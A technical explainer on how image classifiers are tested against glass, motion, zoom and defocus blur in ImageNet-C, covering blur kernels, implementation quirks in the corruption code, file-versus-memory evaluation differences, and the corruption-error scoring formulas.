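# Robustness of image classifiers to glass, motion and zoom blur

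## Blurred images, classifiers and two meanings of robustness

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. Most classifiers learn from sharp photographs, but the pictures they receive in use are often worse because cameras shake, miss their focus or sit behind dirty glass. Researchers therefore blur test photographs and count the extra mistakes. Four of their blurs (glass, motion, zoom and defocus) became standard tests through ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019.

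Even slight blur can cause a classifier to mislabel an image. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) gave a photograph of a cat to VGG-16, then among the leading classifiers, and it correctly classified the image as "Persian Cat". After they blurred the photograph slightly, VGG-16 classified it as "toy poodle". Most people would still recognize the cat, although Dodge and Karam did not test people in that study.

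Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, and excluded one who scored 8%, no better than guessing. On sharp photographs, people averaged about 93%, roughly the same as the networks. On blurred photographs, people did much better than the networks, even those with extra training on blurred dogs. VGG-16 misclassified some distorted photographs that at least nine in ten people got right. The experiment was small (200 test photographs, all of dogs), so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

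That gap has since closed for the strongest models. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, tested 14 vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, on greyscale photographs at eight levels of blur. In seven of them, including current models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, blur reduced accuracy about as much as it did in people. None tolerated more blur than people did. The human data are limited, coming from four observers who saw each photograph for a fifth of a second.

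A model that matches people under those conditions can still do worse on ordinary photographs when they are blurred. For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) collected pictures that blind and low-vision people had taken of household products, and kept only those in which sighted annotators could identify the product. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was right on 98.5% of the pictures with no faults and 78.3% of those where blur was the only fault.

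### What a classifier computes

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A classifier turns that grid into a list of probabilities, one per category, and its answer is the category with the highest. Most classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $\mathbf{x}$ by a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $\phi$:

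$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \phi(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Units in the early layers process small patches of the image, and units in later layers combine their outputs. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output for an image with the correct label and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error.

The labelled images usually come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The competition it describes used a subset with 1,000 categories, made up of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one correct label. Researchers who write that a model was "trained on ImageNet" usually mean the 2012 version of that subset, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and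 actions* (2021). That version has about 1.2 million training images. More than 100 of its categories are dog breeds, so a classifier can recognise a dog but still be marked wrong for choosing the wrong breed. Some researchers use a more lenient measure, top-5 accuracy, which credits the classifier if the correct label is among the five it rates most probable.

### Why a good test score says little about altered images

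A classifier could memorise its training images, so researchers score it on images they held back. For ImageNet these are 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) recounts that the organisers gathered them by a process that closely followed the one used for the training photographs. The test is therefore a fair check for memorisation, but its photographs share whatever peculiarities the training photographs have.

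One of those peculiarities is sharpness. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that people who upload pictures to Flickr tend to take several and post the best. The paper concludes that a score on held-out ImageNet photographs measures, at best, accuracy on other photographs of similarly high quality. Human vision develops with blurrier input. Jang and Tong (2024) note in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* that much of what people see is blurred or coarse, because the eye resolves fine patterns only near the centre of gaze.

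An image is out of distribution when it is unlike the images in a model's training set. A heavily blurred photograph is out of distribution for a network trained only on sharp ones, and the network's accuracy on sharp test photographs does not show how well it will classify blurred ones. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell from 90.9% on sharp photographs to 61.0% on the same photographs with strong simulated defocus blur, and to 17.4% under the heaviest Gaussian blur they tried.

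Specialised classifiers from 2026 also show that accuracy on unaltered images doesn't reliably predict robustness to blur. The crop-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026) scored 99.57% on unaltered images. It stayed above 90% through the first four of five strengths of Gaussian blur, then dropped to 64.06% at the fifth. A user could not have predicted from the first score where that drop would come. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), two networks that classified images of bowel tissue both did badly under motion blur, and the one with higher accuracy on unaltered images was not consistently more robust.

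### Blur as local averaging

Software blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights, called the blur kernel, normally adds up to one, which keeps the overall brightness the same. In the simplest case, every weight is equal. The table shows a row of eight pixels that crosses an edge from dark (10) to light (100), before and after replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The row is assumed to continue unchanged beyond both ends.

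| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Pixel 4 becomes (10 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 40, and pixel 5 becomes (10 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 70. The blur replaces a single jump of 90 in brightness with three steps of 30, so the edge is softer but in the same place.

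Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours can erase a narrow pattern entirely. In a row of thin light stripes with values 10, 10, 100, 10, 10, 100 and so on, any three neighbouring pixels include one light pixel and two dark ones, so every average is 40 and the stripes become an even grey. A slow change survives, because in a row that rises 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, the average around 30 is still 30.

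Fine detail means rapid changes between nearby pixels, such as those thin stripes. Engineers call these changes high spatial frequencies. Most blurs weaken or remove them but leave broad shapes in place. In the photograph of the cat, single hairs are fine detail, while the outline of the head is a broad shape.

Kernels differ in shape and size. A Gaussian kernel, the kind that made the classifier label the cat a poodle, gives the most weight to the central pixel and less to pixels farther out. Its width, σ (sigma), was 2 pixels in that case. Glass blur imitates the view through a frosted pane, motion blur imitates a moving camera, and zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly toward its subject.

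### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Blur belongs to a wider class of changes that researchers call corruptions: changes made to an image without reference to the model under test, such as blur, noise or fog. "Robustness" to corruptions is easy to confuse with another property of the same name. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, define both. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that ordinary images come from. Plain test accuracy is the probability that $f(x) = y$. Corruption robustness is

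$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $C$ is a set of corruptions and $c(x)$ is the image $x$ after corruption $c$. The expression inside $\mathbb{E}$ is the classifier's accuracy on images with that corruption. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these accuracies over the set, and common corruptions should count for more than rare ones. For example, if three corruptions are equally common and the classifier's accuracies on them are 90%, 80% and 40%, its corruption robustness is 70%.

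Adversarial robustness is often written

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a pattern of small changes to add to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures how large the pattern is, and $b$ is a limit on that size. The formula asks for the accuracy that remains under the most harmful pattern within the limit. As written, one pattern has to serve for every image. Most attacks allow a new pattern for each image, which can only push accuracy lower.

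Corruption robustness measures a classifier's average performance on images damaged without regard to that classifier, while adversarial robustness measures its worst-case performance on images an attacker has altered specifically to fool it. Neither determines the other, so a network can classify nearly every blurred photograph correctly and still fail on all of them once an attacker searches for changes that cause errors.

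The permitted changes also differ in size. Attack studies on ImageNet often limit the change in each pixel value to 4 or 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The three-pixel average in the table, a very mild blur, changed the two pixels at the edge by 30 steps. A guarantee against small tailored changes therefore does not cover even a gentle blur across a strong edge, and experiments are needed to find out whether defences against one help with the other.

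A weakness of the average is that somebody has to choose the set $C$ and the weight of each corruption in it. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark weights its 15 corruptions equally. An average can also hide large drops. The crop-disease classifier lost an average of 9 percentage points over the five strengths of Gaussian blur, but more than 35 at the strongest.

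### Blur in training and blur in testing

Researchers alter images for two purposes, and "data augmentation" can refer to both. Training augmentation alters the training images to make a model more robust, while test-time corruption alters the test images to measure how robust the model already is. Both may use the same software, including the same blur kernel.

Training a network on the same blur used to test it changes what the test measures. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained only on sharp images classified about 20% of a strongly blurred test set correctly. With blur in 10 to 20% of the training images, accuracy passed 80%. That is a real improvement, and useful if it is known which blur a camera will produce, but the second figure no longer measures how well the network handles types of damage that were absent from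 its training.

Vasiljevic and colleagues show that a network can become more robust to one kind of blur without becoming more robust to blur in general. They gave VGG-16 further training on a mix of sharp photographs and photographs with simulated defocus. Its top-5 accuracy under strong defocus rose from 61% to 87%. Under blurs absent from the training mix, its accuracy rose from 69% to 81% for camera shake but fell from 83% to 81% for straight-line motion. The defocus score alone would therefore have overstated the network's general resistance to blur. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and supply four separate ones, including Gaussian blur, for use during model development.

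Even when researchers keep to that rule, they disagree about what a blur score means. Four readings recur:

- Hendrycks and Dietterich hold that improvement on a benchmark as varied as theirs should indicate general robustness.
- A second view is that failures on blur and failures on adversarial perturbations come from the same weakness, so that a remedy for one should help with the other.
- On a more deflationary view the score mostly measures how closely the training images resembled the test, a worry that *LAION-C* (2025) raises for models trained on web images, since blur is commonplace on the web.
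- The remaining objection is that blur computed from a sharp photograph is a poor stand-in for the blur that cameras produce, which can vary from one part of a picture to another.

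## How glass, motion and zoom blur are produced

All four readings rely on scores from images blurred by short programs, and programs for the same named blur can differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich blurred ImageNet's validation photographs and released both the resulting images and the code. Others have since rewritten that code to handle other image sizes, run faster or avoid depending on extra software. Results for "glass blur, severity 3" in two papers can therefore come from different images.

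Severity is how strong a corruption is, from 1 (mildest) to 5. The table gives the settings for full-size images (224 pixels square). These settings come from an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code in yamle, a Python library, and are in pixels except for the number of passes and the zoom columns.

| Severity | Glass: σ, maximum shift, passes | Motion: radius, σ | Zoom: largest factor | Zoom: number of factors | Defocus: radius | Gaussian: σ |
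|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 1, 2 | 10, 3 | 1.11 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 2, 1 | 15, 5 | 1.15 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 15, 8 | 1.20 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.1, 3, 2 | 15, 12 | 1.24 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5, 4, 2 | 20, 15 | 1.30 | 11 | 10 | 6 |

Glass and motion blur use random numbers, so applying them to the same photograph with the same settings gives a slightly different image on each run. Zoom, defocus and Gaussian blur produce the same image every time.

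### Glass blur

Frosted glass bends light irregularly, so neighbouring points of a scene appear slightly out of place. The program imitates this in three steps:

1. It smooths the photograph with a Gaussian kernel of width σ.
2. It goes through the pixels one at a time, from the bottom right corner to the top left. For each pixel it draws a random horizontal and a random vertical offset, limited by the maximum shift, and takes the colour it finds there. It repeats this for the set number of passes.
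3. It smooths the result with the same Gaussian kernel.

Smoothing twice with width σ has nearly the same effect as smoothing once with width √2σ. At severity 5, the two smoothing steps therefore amount to a single Gaussian blur about 2.1 pixels wide, close to severity 2 of plain Gaussian blur. The rest of the damage comes from the displacement, which, unlike a blur kernel, does not average pixels. It makes straight edges ragged, and the second smoothing then softens them.

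By a rough calculation, each severity level displaces pixels more than the last, even though the number of passes in the table goes up and down. If every pass adds an independent random shift, the standard deviation of the total shift in each direction is 0.7 pixels at severity 1, then 1.1, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.2 pixels at severities 2 to 5.

### Random offsets and the line labelled "swap"

The code draws its offsets with the random integer function in NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers. This function excludes the upper limit of the range, so a maximum shift of 4 gives offsets from −4 to 3. At severity 1 the maximum shift is 1, and the only possible offsets are −1 and 0. Each pixel then has four equally likely outcomes: it keeps its colour, or it takes the colour of the pixel above, to the left, or diagonally above and to the left.

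The loop's limits confirm that the offsets are asymmetric. NumPy numbers the rows of a 224-pixel image from 0 to 223, and at severity 1 the loop starts at row 223. An offset of +1 there would point to row 224, which doesn't exist, and the program would stop with an error. Making the offsets symmetric would require changing the loop's limits too.

On a colour image, the next step copies one pixel over another, although a comment in the code labels it "swap". A colour pixel is an array of three numbers, and when the code looks one up, NumPy returns a view of the image's memory, not a copy. If the current pixel is red and the pixel at the offset is blue, the line first writes blue into the current pixel, then writes the current pixel's colour, which is now blue, into the other pixel. Both pixels end up blue. On a greyscale image stored as a two-dimensional array, each pixel is a single number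 and NumPy returns a copy of it, so the same line does swap the two pixels.

At severity 1 the size of the effect follows from the probabilities. Four positions could take a given pixel's colour: its own, and those to the right, below, and diagonally below and to the right. Each takes it with probability 1/4, so the chance that none does is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 \approx 0.32$$

One pass therefore erases nearly a third of the pixel values and duplicates others, whereas true exchanges would erase none. Copying also shifts the picture down and to the right, because each pixel takes its colour, on average, from half a pixel above and half a pixel to the left. After two passes the shift is about one pixel in each direction. True exchanges would cause no overall shift, because each one moves two pixel values the same distance in opposite directions.

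With larger maximum shifts, a pixel can also copy a neighbour that the same pass has already overwritten, so a colour can travel farther than the maximum shift in a single pass.

The glass blur loop is slow because it makes about 98,600 copying steps per photograph at severity 1, or nearly 5 billion for the 50,000 validation images. In yamle, the loop remains only as a comment beside a vectorised version that handles all the pixels in one array operation. That version draws every offset first. NumPy returns copies of the values for this kind of lookup, so the code can write the values from the offset positions into the current pixels, then write the current pixels' old values into the offset positions.

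This is closer to a swap, but it still loses values, because several pixels can pick the same partner and only one of their writes survives. The drift largely disappears. At severity 1, about 68% of pixels keep their own value or get one from below or to the right, and the others get one from above or to the left. Colours also can't move through a chain of positions within one pass. The rewrite therefore blurs images somewhat differently from the original loop at the same settings.

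### Motion blur

A camera that moves while its shutter is open smears each point of the scene into a streak. The ImageNet-C program imitates this by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of pixels along a straight line. It picks the line's angle at random between −45 and 45 degrees. The radius limits the length of the streak, and σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

The original code applies motion blur with ImageMagick, an image-editing program, through a Python interface called Wand. PHP's manual, which documents the same ImageMagick function, describes the weights as Gaussian and recommends a radius larger than σ, which all five ImageNet-C settings have. In the ImageMagick forum thread *feedback on fix to motion-bur in IM 6.4.1-0*, an administrator explained that the kernel's width in pixels is twice the radius plus one. By that rule, the kernels for severities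 1 to 5 are 21, 31, 31, 31 and 41 pixels wide.

Severities 2, 3 and 4 share a kernel width and differ only in σ. If the kernel is centred on the pixel, the weight at either end is about 1% of the central weight at severity 2, 17% at severity 3 and 46% at severity 4. The streak stays the same length, but the blur gets worse because distant pixels count for more.

It is less certain whether the original kernel is centred, extending both ways from the pixel, or one-sided, extending only one way. ImageMagick's behaviour has changed. In the forum thread *possible bug with -motion-blur in IM 6.4.0-10*, a user compared it with other image editors and found its motion blur lopsided, and the developers issued a patch. After the fix, fmw42 found the kernel centred, with equal weights along its length. Equal weights don't match the Gaussian that PHP's manual describes, so the function's name doesn't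 reliably indicate what it does in any given version. The radius, σ and angle in the ImageNet-C code are not enough to tell which shape produced the released images.

The shape of the kernel affects the strength of the blur. At severity 1, where σ is 3, a full Gaussian spreads a point of light with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels. A one-sided kernel, which uses half of the same curve, spreads it by about 1.9 pixels and moves it about 2 pixels to one side. Users can check which kernel their installation applies by blurring a black image that contains one white pixel. The resulting streak is centred on that pixel if the kernel is symmetric and starts there if it is one-sided.

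The Python replacement in yamle is symmetric, but its streaks run in a different direction from ImageMagick's. The code fills the middle column of a square grid with Gaussian weights and rotates the grid by the random angle. An angle of 0 therefore gives a vertical streak, even though the grid is named `horizontal_kernel`. In ImageMagick it gives a horizontal streak, as fmw42's tests show. The original streaks thus lie within 45 degrees of horizontal, and yamle's within 45 degrees of vertical. A horizontal streak softens upright edges such as tree trunks and leaves a level horizon sharp, while a vertical streak does the opposite.

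The texture of the streak can also differ. According to a post in *Angles Blurs (via Convolution kernels)*, another ImageMagick forum thread, ImageMagick looks up a single pixel for each weight along the line, which makes slanted streaks look dotted. The yamle code interpolates when it rotates the kernel, so its streaks are smoother. But it doesn't rescale the weights after rotation, so they may not add up to exactly one, which can slightly change the image's brightness.

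Another Python library, Kornia, has a direction setting for motion blur that lets the user spread the weight evenly along the streak or shift it toward one end.

All of these programs blur the whole picture along one straight line. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) argues that real motion blur rarely looks like this, because the blur varies with an object's distance from the camera.

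### Zoom blur

Zoom blur averages the original photograph with a series of enlarged copies, each cropped around the centre to the original size.

At severity 5 there are eleven zoom factors, from 1.00 to 1.30 in steps of 0.03. With the original, that makes twelve images, each weighted 1/12. A factor of 1.00 leaves the photograph unchanged, so the unenlarged picture counts twice.

Enlarging an image by a factor $z$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre to distance $zr$. A small bright spot 80 pixels to the right of the centre stays there in the unenlarged images, but moves to 82.4 pixels at a factor of 1.03 and to 104 pixels at 1.30. Averaging the images therefore smears the spot outward over 24 pixels, with one sixth of its brightness still at the starting point. A spot 10 pixels from the centre smears over only 3 pixels. The centre stays sharp, so an object whose distinguishing details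 are in the middle of the frame loses little.

Zoom blur weakens objects near the border most, because enlargement pushes them out of the frame. The copy enlarged by 1.30 loses anything more than about 86 pixels to the left or right of the centre. A detail at the very edge appears only in the two unenlarged images, so it keeps a sixth of its strength.

The program adds up separate copies instead of producing the continuous smear a real camera would. At severity 5, the copies of the example spot are 2.4 pixels apart, so fine patterns can leave faint repeated outlines. At severity 2, the zoom factors rise in steps of 0.01, so the copies are only 0.8 pixels apart.

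Severity 1 also has one more zoom factor than its programmer probably intended. The code requests factors from 1 up to, but not including, 1.11 in steps of 0.01, so the list should end at 1.10. Rounding errors in how the computer stores these decimals extend the list to 1.11.

### Defocus and Gaussian blur

Defocus blur, the fourth blur in ImageNet-C, imitates a lens focused at the wrong distance. Its kernel is a disk with a slightly softened edge. Every pixel in the disk has nearly the same weight, so a point of light becomes an even circle. At severity 5 the disk has a radius of 10 pixels and covers 317 pixels.

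A Gaussian kernel has no such edge. Gaussian blur is one of the four extra corruptions for use during model development, and it does not count toward the main ImageNet-C score.

Unlike blurs that treat every part of the image alike and have no preferred direction, motion blur has a direction, zoom blur grows stronger away from the centre, and glass blur moves pixels at random.

### Smaller images and ready-made packages

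Hendrycks and Dietterich also released versions of the benchmark for smaller images, including CIFAR-10-C, which has 32-pixel-wide images, and a 64-pixel version of ImageNet. These versions use smaller settings because a kernel made for a 224-pixel photograph would blur a 32-pixel one beyond recognition. The table compares the severity 5 settings as they appear in yamle.

| Image width | Glass: σ, maximum shift, passes | Motion: radius, σ | Zoom: largest factor | Defocus: radius | Gaussian: σ |
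|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1.5, 4, 2 | 20, 15 | 1.30 | 10 | 6 |
| 64 | 0.9, 2, 2 | 12, 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 0.4, 1, 2 | 9, 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |

Some of these settings scale roughly with image size, but others don't. The defocus radius is between 4% and 5% of the image's width in all three rows. Glass blur is relatively stronger on small images. Its maximum shift is 3.1% of the width of a 32-pixel image, compared with 1.8% at full size, and its smoothing σ is about 1.3% of the width, compared with 0.7%. Severity 5 scores on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are therefore not directly comparable.

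In yamle, every image wider than 64 pixels gets the full-size settings. Most of these are in pixels, so the blur becomes weaker relative to the image as the image grows. A 41-pixel streak covers 18% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 4% of a 1,024-pixel one. Zoom blur is unaffected because its factors scale with the image. The relative strength of glass and motion blur depends on whether the tester blurs a photograph before or after shrinking it to the size the classifier needs.

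Ready-made packages differ in the images they accept and how they produce motion blur. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, available on PyPI, expects a colour image of exactly 224 by 224 pixels. *imagecorruptions* (Rusak and Mitzkus, 2020) accepts images of any size or shape, including greyscale ones. It also drops Wand and replaces the motion blur with new Python code, so its users should check the streaks with the white-pixel test. Rusak and Mitzkus intend the package for testing and advise against using its corruptions in training.

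Albumentations, a library of image transformations, includes a glass blur based on the ImageNet-C code, but its defaults match none of the five ImageNet-C severities. Albumentations' *GlassBlur* page lists a default σ of 0.7, a maximum shift of 4 and two passes, which combines the light smoothing of severity 1 with the large displacements of severity 5. The default mode is a fast approximation, and users have to select the exact one. By default, the function also blurs an image with a probability of only 0.5. This makes sense in training, but in a test it would leave about half the images sharp and make the classifier look more robust than it is.

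### Stored files and images blurred in memory

A tester can either download the released ImageNet-C files or run the code and pass the blurred images straight to the classifier. The two methods can give quite different scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the blurred images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which discards some fine detail and adds small errors on top of the blur.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, both ways in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over the five severities.

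| Blur | Blurred in memory | Released JPEG files | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 40.3% | 31.1% | 9.2 |
| Glass | 26.4% | 19.3% | 7.1 |
| Zoom | 31.6% | 30.1% | 1.5 |
| Motion | no result | 35.3% | – |

The motion blur result is missing because Ford and colleagues could not install all the software the original code needs. They attribute the differences to compression artefacts. It is unclear why zoom blur loses so little.

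Storage also changed how much a training method appeared to help. Ford and colleagues trained a second InceptionV3 on images with added noise. It beat the ordinary network by 13.0 percentage points (39.4% against 26.4%) when glass blur was applied in memory, but by 10.5 points on the released files. For defocus blur, the lead fell from 3.1 points to 1.8. The most extreme case was a noise corruption at severity 5, where the noise-trained network's accuracy dropped from 57% in memory to 10% on the files, even though a person can barely see the difference between the two versions of such an image.

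For this reason, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) kept the two kinds of test separate in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, using both the released files and their own in-memory version for most corruptions, but only the files for glass blur.

Their results show that the choice can affect conclusions as well as scores. Taori and colleagues tested whether models that did better on a corruption than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict also did better than predicted on ObjectNet, a set of unaltered photographs of objects in varied scenes. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always went together, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

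| Blur | Correlation with ObjectNet, in memory | Correlation with ObjectNet, released files |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| Motion | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Zoom | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Robustness to defocus blur appears unrelated to performance on ObjectNet when measured with the in-memory images, but moderately linked to it when measured with the released files. JPEG compression may not fully explain this difference, because Taori and colleagues wrote their own fast versions of the corruptions for the in-memory tests. The figures therefore also reflect any differences between the programs.

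The most reliable way to separate the effect of blur from that of JPEG compression is to blur the images once, test them in memory, then save them as JPEG files and test them again. CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small images, avoids this problem because it is distributed as uncompressed arrays.

Mixing methods can also distort the standard ImageNet-C score, the corruption error, which divides a model's errors on a corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. A model can seem more robust than it is if a tester blurs images in memory but divides by AlexNet's published errors, which come from the JPEG files. InceptionV3's error rate on glass blur is 73.6% in memory and 80.7% on the files, so its corruption error would be about 9% too low. For defocus blur, it would be about 13% too low.

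For others to interpret or repeat a blur test, its report should therefore record:

- the program and its version, including the version of ImageMagick if motion blur uses it
- the actual settings in pixels or zoom factors, since a severity number means different things for different image sizes
- the size of the image when the blur was applied, and any resizing or cropping before or after
- the random seed for glass and motion blur, which lets others reproduce the same images, and the range of angles for motion blur
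- whether the classifier received the images from memory or from files, with the file format and compression quality
- the source of the AlexNet errors, if the result is a corruption error

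## The case for testing on blurs kept out of training

Hendrycks and Dietterich treat a classifier's score on blurred images as an estimate of how it copes with damage its builders did not foresee. Rain, scratches, a failing sensor and a shaking mount can all degrade a camera's images, sometimes at once, and nobody can train a classifier on every such condition. Training on a few of them is not a reliable substitute. The VGG-16 trained on defocus blur, for example, became slightly worse at handling straight-line motion blur. People can cope with an Instagram filter they have never seen. To test a classifier for the same ability, researchers need corruptions that were absent from its training.

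Researchers also need a wide set of held-out distortions. A research team that picks its own distortions can choose the ones its method handles well, and replace them if the results are poor. A fixed, varied set makes this harder and exposes a method's side effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried running a denoising program on images before a network classified them, and the network's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the program probably smoothed away fine detail even in images without noise, which slightly blurred them. A test on noise alone could have made the same program look like an improvement.

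Corruption scores are easy to check, too. Ford and colleagues point out that computing worst-case robustness exactly is intractable for large networks. They knew of only one paper, among the hundreds on adversarial defences published by 2019, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. By contrast, anyone can download the ImageNet-C files and count errors. For this reason, the benchmark's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, recommend using the stored files rather than blurring images in memory.

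Using results on 15 corruptions to predict robustness to unforeseen ones still means generalizing from a sample, which Hendrycks and Dietterich chose by hand. How far the prediction holds depends on the benchmark's rules and scoring, and on a few assumptions about the images.

### The rules

The 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
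- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression

At five severity levels each, they make 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

The training rule loosened between versions. In an early draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote that networks should not be trained on any of the benchmark's 75 corruptions. In the 2019 paper, they discourage such training and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Both versions allow researchers to add any other training set, and the 2019 paper also allows other distortions, such as uniform noise. The rule therefore applies only to the programs that generate the benchmark's corruptions, so researchers can still train on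 photographs that were blurred when taken.

The four extra corruptions for tuning come one from each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (mud or rain on the lens) and saturation.

Later papers have not always followed this design. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts all 19 corruptions as ImageNet-C and scores models on random samples of 100,000 images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the standard 15, but only at severity 5. Neither paper's results are comparable with scores from the original protocol.

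### From error rates to a score

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error averages it over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

Researchers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on everything.

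ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, became the usual test subject in this literature. It misclassifies about 73% of glass-blurred images, averaged over the five levels, and its corruption error is 89. Dividing 73 by 0.89 gives an AlexNet error of about 82%. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists the exact figure, 82.6%, along with those for the other corruptions.

A second score removes clean error, the share of unaltered images a model gets wrong. In the notation of Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, which makes the brackets explicit, it is

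$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, and glass blur adds about 49 percentage points. AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5%, and glass blur adds 39 points. Dividing ResNet-50's increase by AlexNet's and expressing the result as a percentage gives ResNet-50 a relative score of 126. ResNet-50 therefore loses more accuracy to glass blur than AlexNet does, although it still makes fewer mistakes. Relative mCE is the average of this score over the 15 corruptions.

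The table gives the first published blur results for ResNet-50. Its raw errors follow from the published scores and are approximate.

| Blur | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 82.0% | 61% | 75 | 97 |
| Glass | 82.6% | 73% | 89 | 126 |
| Motion | 78.6% | 61% | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom | 79.8% | 64% | 80 | 110 |

ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15 corruptions was 76.7, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Glass blur was its worst corruption by this measure, and progress on it had been slow. VGG-19 had cut clean error from AlexNet's 43.5% to 27.6%, but it scored 98 on glass blur, almost the same as AlexNet, compared with 68 on brightness.

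### What dividing by AlexNet hides

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. The division also makes the score harder to read, because it is no longer the percentage of images the classifier got wrong. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but its average error was about 61%.

The division can also change which corruption looks worst, so calling one the hardest means little without naming the measure. ResNet-50 made about equally many mistakes under defocus and motion blur, but it scored better on defocus because AlexNet had made more mistakes there. Glass blur was ResNet-50's hardest corruption relative to AlexNet, but its error rate was higher on impulse noise, at about 76%. By relative corruption error, elastic distortion was the hardest, at 146, and glass blur was third.

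Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's also implicitly weights some corruptions more than others. Cutting a model's error by 10 percentage points lowers its corruption error by 12 points on glass blur, where AlexNet gets 82.6% of images wrong, but by 18 on brightness, where AlexNet gets 56.5% wrong. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 60% of glass-blurred and 30% of brightened images wrong, and model B gets 50% and 38% wrong. B has the lower average error, 44% against 45%, but A has the lower average corruption error, 63 against 64. Dividing by ResNet-50's errors instead widens A's lead to about six points, 88 against 94.

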